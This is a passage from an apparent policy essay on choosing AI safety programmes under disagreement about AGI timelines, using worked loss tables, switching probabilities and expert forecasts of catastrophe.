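Predd, Baker and colleagues at RAND (2026) look for agreement at a more general level in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that humanity can realise AI's benefits only if people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and if rival powers are stable enough with one another to make that possible. Yuan (2026), in a summary of the same title for Fudan University in Shanghai, highlights their claim that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose the power to decide its own future.

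Starting from the two conditions may be a good way to open talks between governments that distrust each other, because someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 could both accept them. The two would then disagree about how quickly to seek a security agreement and how much to concede for it, and negotiators can't draft one without deciding both.

### The cost of leaving out the size

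Suppose three officials sign a statement saying that the agency should have an office to audit AI developers. The office can be small, medium or large. Each row of the table shows what moving up one size would add.

| Step | Added cost | Harm avoided if early | Harm avoided if late | Worth taking when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a small office | 1 | 6 | 2 | any value |
| Expand it to medium | 4 | 20 | 0 | above 20% |
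| Expand it to large | 10 | 20 | 0 | above 50% |

An official who puts p, the probability of early arrival, at 10% wants to spend 1 point on the office. One who puts it at 35% wants to spend 5, and one who puts it at 60% wants to spend 15. All three support audits, but their disagreement about timelines leads to a fifteen-fold difference in the budgets they want, and the statement they signed doesn't help the treasury choose an amount.

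Leaving the size open is sometimes the right decision. The small office is worthwhile at any p, so the officials should open it at once instead of waiting until they agree about the large one. But this can cause problems if the public takes their signatures to mean that the size is settled. The official at 10% may then have endorsed an office 15 times as expensive as the one she wanted, and the official at 60% may find that a token office has used up the political support for audits. If the agreement doesn't include its reasons, the officials also can't tell from it when it will break down. Here it breaks down at the second step, which they could have worked out in advance.

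Vague wording makes this worse. Everyone can sign a promise that developers will act "responsibly" because it doesn't commit them to anything. If officials leave out their reasons, they should at least specify the measure, for example by saying which models the office will audit and how often.

### Publishing the switching probabilities

The agency could publish the probabilities at which its choice would change, without publishing its own p. It might say that the slow programme is best for anyone who puts the chance of early arrival below about 31%, the mixed programme for anyone between 31% and 46%, and the crash programme for anyone higher. Readers could then compare these figures with their own estimates. Robalino and Lempert's map for the carbon tax worked this way.

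People can then see whether they need to argue. The last column gives the extra expected loss from the other person's choice, calculated with each person's own p.

| Their estimates of p | Their choices | Extra loss each sees in the other's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 32% and 45% | Mixed and mixed | None |
| 60% and 90% | Crash and crash | None |
| 29% and 33% | Slow and mixed | 1.2 and 1.5 |
| 20% and 60% | Slow and crash | 24 and 28 |

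The people at 60% and 90% are further apart than those at 32% and 45%, but neither pair has anything to settle before the agency acts, because the two people in each pair choose the same programme. The people at 29% and 33% choose different programmes but have little reason to argue for long, since the two choices are nearly equally good. The people at 20% and 60% do have to argue or bargain. The table helps them bargain by showing that the mixed programme would be only 7 points worse than the slow one for the first person, and 9 points worse than the crash programme for the second. Both might accept that to avoid a risk of losing 24 or 28 points.

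This method also makes it less damaging when experts revise their timelines, because the revision may make little difference to the decision. Suppose "early" means before the start of 2035. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their medians to later years. Kokotajlo's went from 2028 to 2030 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. If the agency had relied on either of them, p would have stayed above 50% and the crash programme would still have been best. Lifland's new median of 2035 would have put p at roughly 50%, close enough to the switching probability of 46% that the crash and mixed programmes would have been almost equally good.

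The same approach works for estimates of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. If a safety measure is worth funding when that chance is above 0.5%, people who accept these figures can support it without discussing how fast AI will improve. They would need to discuss the speed of progress if the threshold were 3%, because only the estimate for rapid progress is above that.

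Aryeh Englander, who has researched how to estimate such risks, recommends that an analyst first work out, at least roughly, at which probabilities of catastrophe the decision would change, and only then collect estimates from experts, models and prediction markets. If the decision would be the same anywhere between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate lies in that range, the analyst can stop. Otherwise she should ask whether more research is worthwhile, break the question into parts, put each part to people who understand it, and repeat the process. Englander admits that setting the thresholds is difficult. Breaking up the question is also laborious. His own team's attempt filled 147 pages and was still incomplete when they published it.

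In 2018 Ryan Sriver, Robert Lempert and two colleagues published a study that applied this order to a real investment decision, whether the Port of Los Angeles should strengthen its facilities against extreme floods at their next upgrade. They first looked for the future conditions in which the work would pass a cost-benefit test. Then they asked whether projections of sea-level rise made those conditions likely enough to justify the money. They also did a conventional analysis, which began by combining the best science into one set of probabilities. The two methods led to similar recommendations, so starting with the thresholds did not make the advice worse. It also let the port see which scientific disagreements mattered to its decision. An AI agency will have much less evidence for judging whether its conditions are likely enough, because sea-level projections draw on long records and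 physical models.

The agency also has to say what its switching probabilities refer to. The median member of the institute's expert panel gave AGI an 80% chance of existing before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these gives rough probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60% for the three dates. The panel's forecast therefore favours the slow programme if that programme's institutions need until 2039 to be ready, the mixed one if they need until 2050, and the crash programme if they need until 2065. This assumes that the losses stay the same and that AGI, as the panel defines it, counts as transformative AI. People who accept the same forecast could therefore disagree about p only because they are thinking of different dates. Lohn suspects that imprecise terms account for some of the disagreement about AI risk. Stating a date and a definition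 beside each switching probability would remove that source of disagreement.

### Where the method fails

Publishing thresholds doesn't help much when they fall inside the range that people are disputing. In the 2023 study, the two groups' final medians for existential catastrophe were 0.12% and 20%. If the $1 billion measure against a $10 trillion catastrophe removes a tenth of the risk, it breaks even at 0.1%, and the typical member of either group could support it. If it removes a hundredth, it breaks even at 1%, and only the typical member of the concerned group could. Any measure with a break-even probability between 0.12% and 20% will divide the groups in this way, and many expensive measures probably fall in that range.

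The agency could try to settle the dispute with research, and the loss table shows how much that could help. Suppose officials think the right value of p is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. They would act on 40% and choose the mixed programme, with an expected loss of 40. If a study could establish which figure was right, they would choose the slow programme at 20% or the crash programme at 60%, and their expected loss would be 32. The study is therefore worth up to 8 points. But answering one of the best questions in the 2023 project would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. A similar change here would move people from 20% and 60% to about 21% and 59%, and neither side would choose a different programme.

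People can also dispute the stakes, and then a single pair of thresholds will mislead them. The table gives the range of probabilities in which the mixed programme is best if early losses are larger or smaller than the agency thinks.

| Early losses, compared with the agency's | Mixed programme is best when p is |
|---|---|
| One-third as large | between 57% and 72% |
| The same | between 31% and 46% |
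| 3 times as large | between 13% and 22% |
| 10 times as large | between 4% and 8% |

Someone who puts p at 20% should choose the slow programme if she accepts the agency's estimate of early losses, the mixed programme if she thinks those losses are three times as large, and the crash programme if she thinks they are ten times as large. The agency can publish all four rows so that readers can find the one that fits their view. This is more useful than a single pair of thresholds, but readers can still disagree about both p and the size of the losses, and research on AI progress can settle only the disagreement about p.

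The period over which officials count harm also affects the stakes. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its two groups about the next thousand years and included large falls in population or wellbeing, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. A policy that counts distant harms might therefore divide the two groups much less than one that stops at 2100, but only if the sceptics think acting now could reduce a danger they expect centuries later, and many might not.

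Whoever draws up the loss table also has some control over the thresholds. An advocate of early action can lower the first switching probability without mentioning timelines, by persuading the agency that the slow programme would do even worse in the early future. Arguing about the losses can be more productive than arguing about p, because officials can check how long it takes to train staff or how much a rule costs to obey. They can't check how much damage misaligned AI would do, which accounts for most of the early loss.

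The thresholds might influence the estimates that people compare with them. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for a percentage. The difference was about a million-fold, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, but thought that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. If the format of a question can change people's estimates this much, a printed figure of 31% could easily pull a hesitant reader's estimate towards it. The agency should ask its advisers to write down their own p before it shows them where the programmes switch.
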